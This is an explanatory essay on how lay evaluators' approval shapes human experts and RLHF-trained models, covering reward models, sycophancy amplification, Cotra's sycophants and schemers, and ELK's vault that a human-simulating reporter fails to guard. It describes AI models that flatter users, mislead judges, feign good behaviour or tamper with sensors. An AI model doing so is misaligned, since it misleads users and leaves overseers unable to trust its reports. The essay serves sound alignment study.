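# Experts and AI systems shaped by the judgments of lay evaluators

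## How a layperson's judgment can form the expert it judges

People who ask a doctor, a tax adviser or an AI system a question usually know less about the subject than the adviser does. They can seldom check the answer, so they judge it by whether it makes sense to them, whether it sounds competent, and sometimes whether they like it. These judgments determine whom they believe, and they can also change the adviser. Clients return to advisers they approve of, and AI developers collect people's judgments of answers and adjust their systems to earn more favorable ones. Over time, laypeople help shape the advisers they rely on, and researchers disagree about what kind of adviser this produces.

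A *source* is an expert or AI system that answers questions, and a *lay judge* is a person who evaluates those answers with less expertise in the field than the source. *Approval* is the judge's favourable verdict, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Whom should a novice believe?

The older version of the problem leaves the expert alone and asks only whom to trust. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the question in a form that later writers could work with. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which of them deserves more trust. He must decide as a novice, because lack of time, money or ability keeps him from learning the field first, and he has no opinion of his own on the question that he would be willing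 to rely on. He might still have five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the two experts give, including how well each answers the other's objections;
- agreement from further experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to rate them, which include degrees and other credentials;
- signs of interests or biases that could distort what either one says;
- the track record of each on past questions.

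Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of his five sources of evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know whether the astronomers were right. A juror who has to weigh two expert witnesses, however, cannot look up how often each has been right before.

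### From choosing an expert to changing one

In this problem, both experts exist before the novice judges them, and his verdict determines what he believes without changing the experts. This assumption is fair when a patient judges once, but not when the judging is repeated and the experts have a stake in the results.

Goldman partly notices this. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is a poor guide wherever there is a lucrative market for it, and he grants that a well-coached witness can look better informed than she is. He also mentions the expert whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, who has an economic interest in testifying strongly today because her reputation as a defence witness depends on it. Goldman treats these as reasons for the novice to be careful, but they are also examples of an audience changing its experts, and therefore changing how much the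 five kinds of evidence are worth.

There are three routes by which the verdict can do this.

The first way is *selection*, in which experts whom laypeople disfavour drop out. Suppose half the financial advisers in a town are blunt and half are soothing, and clients keep leaving the blunt ones. After ten years, most of the remaining advisers are soothing, although none of them has changed what he says. AI companies can likewise use people's judgments to select among versions of a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how chat applications sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and how some developers use the replies only to compare models.

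With *incentive*, the same expert keeps working but changes what she says. The defence witness may know that the evidence is weaker than her testimony suggests, and may admit this to a friend. But Goldman points out that interests can also bias an opinion the expert holds sincerely, in which case she would tell her friend the same thing she tells the court.

*Training* changes how an expert tends to answer. A favourable verdict makes similar answers more likely next time, without anyone having to decide to slant them. People also pick up habits from praise, but AI developers train their systems deliberately, by changing the numbers inside the model that determine its output.

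The effects of selection, incentives and training can look alike from outside. Goldman reports a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Drug companies are hardly lay judges, but the same three explanations are possible. The companies may have funded researchers or drugs that already looked promising, the researchers may have adjusted their conclusions to suit the funder, or years of industry work may have changed how they read evidence. The percentages are consistent with all three, but the remedies differ. A witness who shades her testimony for a fee can stop once the fee is removed, whereas a trained disposition persists even when nobody is judging.

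Repeated judging can change the judge as well. The blogger yondonfu observes in *Supervising unreliable experts* that supervisors in organisations pick up "good enough" knowledge of a field from peer reviews and retrospectives, without becoming experts in it. So it may be too strict to assume that a novice stays a novice in some of the cases below.

### How AI developers train on human verdicts

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or *RLHF*. To see how it works, suppose a user writes, "A raise would push me into the next tax bracket and I'd take home less, so how do I politely turn it down?"

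The user is mistaken, because in an ordinary bracket system the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. If the rate is 20 percent up to 50,000 and 40 percent above that, a raise from 49,000 to 52,000 adds 1,000 in tax and leaves him 2,000 better off, assuming he doesn't lose any income-tested benefits. A source that informs him will explain this, while one that merely goes along with him will draft the letter.

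A language model that has only been trained to predict the next bit of text mostly continues whatever text it receives. When Lambert gives such a model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues into governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. So developers first train it to answer questions, using example questions with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for the whole procedure with OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and did the judging.

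**Preference comparisons.** The model now produces several answers to the same question, and a person says which is better. A *preference comparison* is a choice between two answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers for each question, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. He also notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect. It only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

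The judges' instructions also matter. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told the judges to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The judges were contractors who had not asked the questions themselves, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

**The reward model.** People cannot grade every answer that training requires. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, on the comparisons. It takes in a question and an answer and gives out a single number, the score $r$. The scores are supposed to predict people's choices by this rule:

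$$P(\text{judge prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen over one with the same score, about 73 percent if it leads by one point, and about 88 percent if it leads by two. Training raises the scores of answers that judges chose relative to those they rejected. Only the differences between scores matter, so no particular score means that an answer is true.

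InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons it had learned from, and 69.6 percent of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. These figures don't measure whether the preferred answers were true.

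**Adjusting the answering model.** In each cycle, the model answers a new batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the answering model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 questions and no human labels at this stage, so the contractors' judgment reached the answering model only through the reward model. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

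**A limit on drift.** Without some restraint the model can wander into whatever happens to score well. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, so that training maximizes, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

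where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would have given it. An answer that has become much more likely than it was at the start costs more. The number $\beta$ sets the price. A low $\beta$ means high *optimization pressure*: training favours higher-scoring answers more strongly.

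Lambert derives that, if the optimization works perfectly, the final probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. As a rough example, suppose that on the tax question the starting model corrects the user 60 percent of the time and drafts the refusal letter 40 percent of the time, and that the letter scores one point higher because about 73 percent of judges would prefer it. With $\beta = 1$, the final model drafts the letter 64 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it does so 97 percent of the time, so nearly every user gets the letter even though about a quarter of judges would prefer the correction.

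If the judges prefer the correction, the share of corrections instead rises, by the same calculation, from 60 percent to 80 with $\beta = 1$, and to almost 99 with $\beta = 0.25$. The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't affect whether it moves towards the truth.

RLHF became a standard recipe in 2022 and is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on answers that a program can check and on verdicts from other AI models. A popular variant of RLHF, direct preference optimization, trains the answering model directly on the judges' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

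### Correct, approved, and predicted to be approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards, each of which could pass for a measure of "a good answer". The first is correctness, which is impractical to measure at scale because establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit. The second is the approval of actual judges, who are individuals short of time. They miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The third is predicted approval, which training uses as an automatic stand-in for the judges' approval. In ordinary RLHF, this is the reward model's score.

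Here is how they might fall out for the tax question, with a judge who shares the user's mistake.

| Answer | Correct? | Does the judge approve? | Does the reward model predict approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curt line telling him to take the raise | Yes | No, it seems to brush him off | No |
| The same advice with the sum worked out | Yes | Yes, the sum persuades him | Yes |
| A short, gracious refusal letter | No, it accepts the mistake | Yes | Yes |
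| The letter with five headings and a page of padding | No | No, he finds it tedious | Yes, because longer answers won many earlier comparisons |

The table is invented, but Wen and colleagues measured a similar gap while preparing an experiment on computer programs. Their judges were students of computing or electronics who had ten minutes for each program. In a pilot study, the judges mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average. For training, the researchers therefore built a substitute for the judges by hand. It counted a program as approved if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, whereas a correct program had to pass all of them, 34 on average. The substitute's verdicts correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one judge and another. Correctness correlated with the judges' verdicts at only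 0.49, so it predicted their approval less well than the two simple tests did.

RLHF directly trains a model only to raise the approval that a reward model predicts. If the predictions are good, actual approval rises too, and if the judges also approve of correct answers, so does correctness. The reward model inherits the judges' weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues stress, and it can add faults of its own. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare scraps of text because an accident of the reward model's training gave those scraps a high score. A judge would notice that repetition at once, but is much less likely to notice an error he makes himself.

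### What is in dispute

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the source becomes. It may become a flatterer. It may learn to work out what the judge would believe and tell him that, which is harder to notice because it will be right whenever he would be. Or, if it already knows a great deal, it may learn what the judge was aiming at without copying his mistakes, and become more accurate than he is.

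There is a long record of human experts who depend on lay approval, but it is unclear how much of it applies to trained models. Other questions need experiments. Do lay judges prefer pleasing answers to informative ones, and how often? Does training a system on their verdicts make its errors harder for them to catch? Does a system that has learned to please still hold the right answer internally, in a form someone could retrieve? Can anyone arrange the judging so that the man with the raise prefers to hear that he should take it?

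## The case that training on approval produces a source that pleases

On most tax questions, the answer a lay judge approves of is also correct, so training on the judge's verdicts makes a model more likely to answer correctly. The man who wants to turn down his raise because he thinks the extra tax would exceed it is an exception. If the judge shares his mistake, training favours writing the letter that refuses the raise, and nothing in the procedure corrects for this.

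The argument that training on approval produces a model that flatters assumes fairly little. It requires only that the judges share a leaning towards the pleasing answer on some questions, not that they are foolish in general. (If half of them picked the pleasing answer and half the correct one, the two would score alike and training would favour neither.) A model that pleases scores as well as one that informs where judges approve of the correct answer, so those questions don't weed it out, and it scores higher where they prefer a wrong one. Optimizing harder therefore produces more correct answers where the judges are right and more pleasing errors where they are wrong.

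### Two early statements

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made a version of this argument in *What failure looks like*, before RLHF became standard. He worried that machine learning improves people's ability to get what they can measure, which may not be what they want. In the discussion under the post, he imagined developers training a system to do whatever it predicts will lead to "videos that people rate as acceptable". He thought this would probably prevent the crudest disasters, since a viewer can see whether a robot is killing people. But the videos would still look fine once things had gone wrong in ways too complicated for viewers to follow, so approval would filter out only the failures that laypeople can recognise.

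Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future. His median guess was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In reply, Carl Shulman doubted the in-between state could last, because people with fairly well-behaved AI systems would use them to build better ones and to undo earlier damage, such as the manipulation from maximizing clicks.

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares the judge to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. There are three kinds of applicants. *Saints* want to look after the child's long-term interests. *Sycophants* do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. *Schemers* have their own plans and behave well until they have the job.

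The child can try several tests. Asking the candidates to explain their strategies favours whoever sounds best to an eight-year-old. Picking the candidate whose decisions most resemble the child's own would mean running the company on an eight-year-old's judgment. After a trial period, the child would hire whoever made things seem to go best, whether or not they did. In Cotra's analogy, the hiring process stands for training, which searches through a large space of possible models for one that performs well.

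Cotra mainly stresses that the child can't tell saints, sycophants and schemers apart, but sycophants can also have an advantage. A saint will sometimes tell the child something unwelcome, such as that it is time to go to the dentist, and get a lower rating for it. Selecting for approval doesn't remove schemers either, because they can please the child as well as sycophants do, but the argument in this section doesn't depend on them.

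One of Cotra's examples is a financial adviser model that wins approval when its customers make a lot of money. It may learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the reported returns are excellent. People may find out later and rate those answers lower, but Cotra thinks it unclear whether this would train the model to correct its customers' errors or to hide its own mistakes better. She also reports the optimists' reply that a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check may also be honest on questions they can't.

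Both authors were writing about future, very capable systems, and neither had measurements. They give a reason to expect flattery but don't say how much of it a given bias in the judges would produce.

### How pressure multiplies a small preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this effect for one common kind of pleasing, agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. They classify each answer as agreeing with the belief or correcting it, and ask how the share of agreeing answers changes between the starting model and the final one.

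Shapira and colleagues start from the same result for perfect optimization that Lambert derives. Let $k = 1/\beta$ be the optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues call this pressure $\beta$, which reverses the notation used above. Training then multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{kr}$ and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The final share of agreeing answers is the average of $A e^{kr}$ under the starting model, divided by the average of $e^{kr}$. Subtracting the starting share gives the change:

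$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{kr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers to the question. The covariance is positive if the agreeing answers tend to be the ones with large multipliers, and then agreement rises. It is negative if the correcting answers have them, and then agreement falls. Since an answer can only agree or correct here, the same change can also be written as

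$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

where $p$ is the share of agreeing answers at the start, and the two $m$'s are the average multipliers among the agreeing and the correcting answers.

Suppose all agreeing answers share one reward, all correcting answers share another, and judges prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. Under the rule that links rewards to choices, the reward for agreeing must then be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. Each unit of pressure therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5.

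Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. At pressure 2, the agreeing answers have a multiplier of 2.25 and the correcting answers a multiplier of 1, so the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 2.25 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.25$. The change is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.25 / 1.25 = 0.16$, and the model now agrees 36 percent of the time. At pressure 5 it agrees about 65 percent of the time, which is already more often than the judges preferred agreement. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

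| Agreement at the start | Pressure 2 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 37% |
| 20% | 36% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

The judges are the same in every row, but the starting model varies in how firmly it corrects the user. The factor $p(1-p)$ captures the effect of this variation. It is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect practically disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. If the model never produces the agreeing answer, the reward cannot make that answer more common.

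This is an important limit on the argument, with two qualifications. First, $p$ is measured on the question with the user's mistake in it, so knowing the answer protects the model only if it corrects the mistake. A model might explain tax brackets well when asked about them and still draft the letter when asked for a letter. Second, as the top row of the table shows, a model that agrees only 1 percent of the time barely changes at pressure 2, but strong pressure can still make it agree much more often. If developers repeat the procedure starting from the improved model, the pressures add up. Three rounds at pressure 2 would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20 percent to about 74 percent.

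Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by *best-of-N* selection: they draw N answers from a model, score them all, and return the highest-scoring one. Increasing N increases the pressure. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance for this method, with an answer's rank among the model's possible answers replacing $e^{kr}$. In the simplified example, the method returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, which happens 59 percent of the time with four draws and 97 percent with sixteen. Because only the ranking matters, these percentages would be the same even if judges preferred agreement just 51 percent of the time.

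### What the judges have to prefer

Real answers vary, of course. Some agreeing answers are charming and some are embarrassing, and the judges' preference depends on which ones they see. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a *mixed-pair bias statistic* for each question. Take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, weighted by how often the starting model would produce them. For each pair, find the probability $P$ that a judge prefers the agreeing answer, convert it into log-odds, and average:

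$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

Pairs of two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, don't contribute to $B$ because they can't create a gap between the groups. If the judges' choices follow the rule the reward model assumes, and there are enough comparisons, $B$ equals the difference between the average rewards of the two groups. In the example above, $B$ is 0.405.

Human choices won't follow the rule perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive $B$ still guarantees a higher average reward for agreement if it is large enough relative to the reward model's errors on these pairs. For instance, if every choice probability is between 10 and 90 percent, a $B$ of 0.405 is enough as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

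Using log-odds means that agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat the corrections 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1 percent. Agreement wins 54 percent of the comparisons overall, but the tenth answer's heavy losses pull $B$ down to about −0.09.

This is not reassuring, because the average reward determines the direction of change only when pressure is below about 0.1. Above that, training drops the grovelling answers and makes the good flattery more common. A model that started at 20 percent agreement would reach about 34 percent at pressure 2, almost as much as if the grovelling answers had never existed.

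The reverse can also happen. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers score well and most corrections score badly, but a few corrections score extremely well. Weak pressure then increases agreement, while strong pressure reduces it because it favours whichever group contains the highest-scoring answers. More pressure therefore doesn't always produce more flattery. If a worked sum persuades the judges better than any letter could, and the starting model sometimes produces one, hard training will make the model produce it more often.

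Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges would lean towards agreement. The first is that a judge may find an answer that agrees with the user kinder or more supportive, even if she knows the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of preference data by Sharma and colleagues that fits this explanation. The second is that the judge may share the user's false belief and choose the answer she thinks is right.

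The second explanation leads Shapira and colleagues to what they call the *author-coupling conjecture*. If judges favour their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because that person already holds any misconception in the question. Training on these verdicts should then make a model agree with users more than training on independent judges' verdicts would. If so, a chat application that asks users to compare answers to their own questions would collect more flattering data than independent contractors like InstructGPT's would supply. Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and independent judges would help less with a mistake as widespread as the one about tax brackets.

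Hiring more judges doesn't solve the problem either, because voting cancels errors in different directions but strengthens a bias that the judges share. If eleven people vote on each pair, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the agreeing answer, the majority chooses it about 75 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the majority verdicts would learn a larger gap, and each unit of pressure would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 3 instead of 1.5.

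Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that judges who work under sustained stress may come to reward different answers, and that a persistent shift of this kind would survive averaging and enter the reward model. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but give no evidence that stress does bias the data. Their reasoning about averaging applies equally to a persistent preference for answers that agree with the judge.

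### What public reward models score higher

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models lean towards agreement with the user. They used versions of factual questions, from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, in which the user puts pressure on the model. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that he thinks so but isn't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

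For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to be accurate and to correct the user. They scored all 128 with three reward models that other groups had trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across the three reward models, despite their range in size from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

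On most of the prompts, the reward models therefore gave higher average scores to answers that corrected the user. But the training would still make the model less accurate for a substantial minority of mistaken users, which is enough for the approval argument.

The researchers next split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Some of this result was almost guaranteed, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the test does show that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, and that the average reward predicted the direction of the change well enough despite the exceptions described above.

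They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more agreement afterwards. This fits the theory, but they compared only one pair of models, and the training changed many things besides agreement.

There are other reasons for caution:

- The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and actual training has neither.
- The reward models are public and fairly small. Companies often use much larger ones and don't publish them, so the 30 to 40 percent may not hold for commercial systems.
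- The two sets of answers may differ in style. An answer written to support someone could be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for its length or emotional tone. Part of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for that style.
- The equal split of 64 and 64 makes the rewards easier to compare, but says nothing about how often a model would agree on its own. The results therefore give the direction of the change and not its size.
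- A few prompts hardly fit the definition. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and there is no false belief in that to correct.

### Taking away the reward for agreeing

If agreement grows because it earns extra reward, developers could subtract the extra. Shapira and colleagues derive how much to subtract. They look for a final model that agrees with a false belief no more often than the starting model did, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer. Exactly one model meets this description, and developers would get it by deducting a fixed *agreement penalty* from the reward of every agreeing answer:

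$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

In the 60 percent example, $\lambda$ is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405, at every pressure. The deduction cancels the agreeing answers' lead, so the model stays at 20 percent. If the correcting answers already have the larger average multiplier, the penalty is zero and training can still reduce agreement.

The penalty doesn't make the source honest, because the model still agrees with the false belief as often as it did before training. The penalty also doesn't change the rewards within each group, so training still favors the most charming of the agreeing answers.

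To apply a penalty for agreeing with users, developers need to detect whether an answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because people often imply their views, and a model can subtly endorse a view by mentioning some points and omitting others. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and training against it may teach the model to exploit them. Developers also need to know that the user is wrong, since penalizing agreement with users who are right would punish correct answers. They know this for test questions with established answers, but not for questions nobody has checked, which are the ones where they depend on lay judgment.

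Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all questions with false beliefs, which holds agreement steady on average, because a separate penalty for each question would take a lot of resources and might not work on new questions. They cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that the derived penalty preserves more of the other benefits of RLHF than a cruder one does, and Shapira and colleagues leave that to later work.

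### Does a pleasing source have to want approval?

People often object that this kind of argument presupposes a motive. Cotra's sycophants "single-mindedly pursue human approval", but why should a system care about rewards just because people used them to train it?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system with rewards generally shouldn't make it a reward optimizer, which he defines as a system that would reliably choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, a reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the meal, such as noticing that the pizza shop is close. Those thoughts were mostly about friends and pizza, so the person comes to like evenings out and need not come to care about the reward itself.

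Turner gives a similar account of an AI. A human presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens whatever in the AI led it to do so. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its past decisions were about rubbish. Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that reliably goes along with reward. He doesn't rule out systems that care about reward, but he thinks explaining how one would arise takes a specific story.

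One can accept all of this and keep the approval argument, which requires only that reward, in Turner's phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If the judge rewards agreement, as the human in Turner's example rewarded tidying, whatever in the model led it to agree becomes stronger, and it agrees more. The model doesn't have to know that judges exist or want anything from them. The calculation that took the model from 20 percent agreement to 65 uses only the starting probabilities and the rewards, not a motive. The man with the raise gets the same letter whether the model agrees out of habit or wants his approval.

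The objection does weaken the more alarming predictions. Cotra suggests that a sycophant might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to check on it. That would take something like a goal, which the system could pursue by means that nobody had rewarded. A habit is more limited and clumsier. A model that has only a habit of agreeing might praise a weak essay even when its author has asked for harsh criticism and would have approved of receiving it.

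Turner's point about selection also supports the opposing case. Where judges reward correct answers, training strengthens whatever produces correct answers, and corrections scored higher on most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tested. Training on many questions will push a model towards agreeing on some and correcting on others. Shapira and colleagues' formula treats each question separately, so it can't predict what the model will do with a question no judge has seen.

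## The case that the learner will model its judge

A model trained on people's verdicts will also meet questions that no judge could have answered reliably. It might answer them from what it has learned about the world, or it might predict what a judge would believe and say that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that these two ways of answering can be impossible to tell apart during training. They were considering systems that know far more than the people training them.

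### The vault and its reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the *SmartVault*, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever robber, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried them out. People rate some of these predicted videos, a reward model learns from the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the reward model scores highly.

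People rate only a video of what happens, so a plan that stops the robber gets a high rating, but so does one that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to guard against his own security system.

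To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. Otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. So the information is at least somewhere in its computation, but the owner needs a way to get it out. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

The obvious approach is to attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on situations they fully understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then hope it will answer just as honestly when they can't tell what happened.

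### Two reporters with the same training record

Suppose a robber puts up a screen between one frame of the video and the next. The screen shows a perfect picture of the diamond on its pedestal, and he leaves with the real one. The owner asks whether the diamond is still there.

A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it in the owner's terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds that the diamond is in the robber's bag and answers no.

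A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the list of actions to work out what a person would conclude from them. The video shows a diamond and the actions look innocent, so the simulator answers yes.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
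| A robber takes it behind a screen | A diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |
| The diamond stays, but the camera develops a fault | An empty pedestal | "It's there" | "It's gone" |

The training examples resemble the top two rows because people can label those cases with confidence. Both reporters answer all of them correctly. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the labels, and neither reporter makes any, so the labels don't favor either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip.

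If people make mistakes, the labels favour the simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 labelled situations, a reflection makes an empty pedestal look occupied, so people label the diamond as present. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, which training counts as 50 errors, while the simulator gives the same wrong answers as the people and gets a perfect score. Random mistakes wouldn't have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them, but a model of the judge can learn any systematic mistake. For instance, if everyone who labels tax questions shares the mistake about tax brackets, a model that answers correctly does worse in training than one that repeats the mistake.

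Christiano and colleagues set labelling mistakes aside for most of their argument because they see several ways to reduce them. Developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better. They could also train an AI to point out how a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. If training needed a billion labels with no systematic mistakes, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be achievable. Even with perfect labels, though, a reporter that answers truthfully and one that predicts what the labeller would say would do equally well in training.

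### Simulating a judge and flattering him

Unlike the flatterer, the simulator gives the judge's conclusion whether or not he would like it. The two are easy to confuse because both tell people false things that they are inclined to accept. In the bottom row of the table, the simulator tells the owner that his diamond is gone when it is safe. It would also call his security plan hopeless if the people who labelled its training data would have thought so.

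For the man with the raise, it matters whose beliefs the model has learned to predict. If tax accountants labelled the training data, a simulator would tell him to take the raise. A flatterer might still write his refusal letter if the accountants had rewarded gracious answers. If the judges shared his mistake, both would write the letter, and no one could tell from it which kind of model had written it. The two also behave alike in a conversation imagined by Astral Codex Ten, in which a user asks for a superintelligent insight. The model calculates what he is most likely to believe and tells him that his outgroup causes all problems, which delights him.

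Asking the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion can distinguish a model that flatters users from one that simulates a fixed group of judges. The flatterer's answer should shift towards the hint, while the simulator should give the same wrong answer both times. A penalty for agreeing with users would therefore do little to correct the simulator.

If developers ask judges whether an answer is true, a model can do well by predicting the judges' beliefs. If they ask which of two answers is better, predicting the judges' tastes also helps. As with flattery, the model can do this without wanting to please anyone, because simulating a judge is one way to compute answers that match the judge's labels.

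### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game. A *builder* proposes a method for training the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor turns out to reason.

The builder might start by getting labels from someone who knows more than an observer does, such as a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few others finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates that observer gives the wrong answer and scores worse than the direct translator. But the breaker can propose a reporter that simulates an observer who checks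 all hundred. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that no person could think of, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through physics that people don't understand.

AI assistants could then teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that training a network to explain something may take much more computation than training one to predict it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If developers can't use much more computation than it took to train the predictor, people may never learn everything it has learned. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed people available and still leave out what only the predictor has learned.

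A more speculative proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best picture for predicting video might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict the video and still be unable to label where the diamond is. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

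### Penalizing the simulator

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps developers could separate them by how they work. They could add a penalty to the training score that is larger for the simulator than for the translator.

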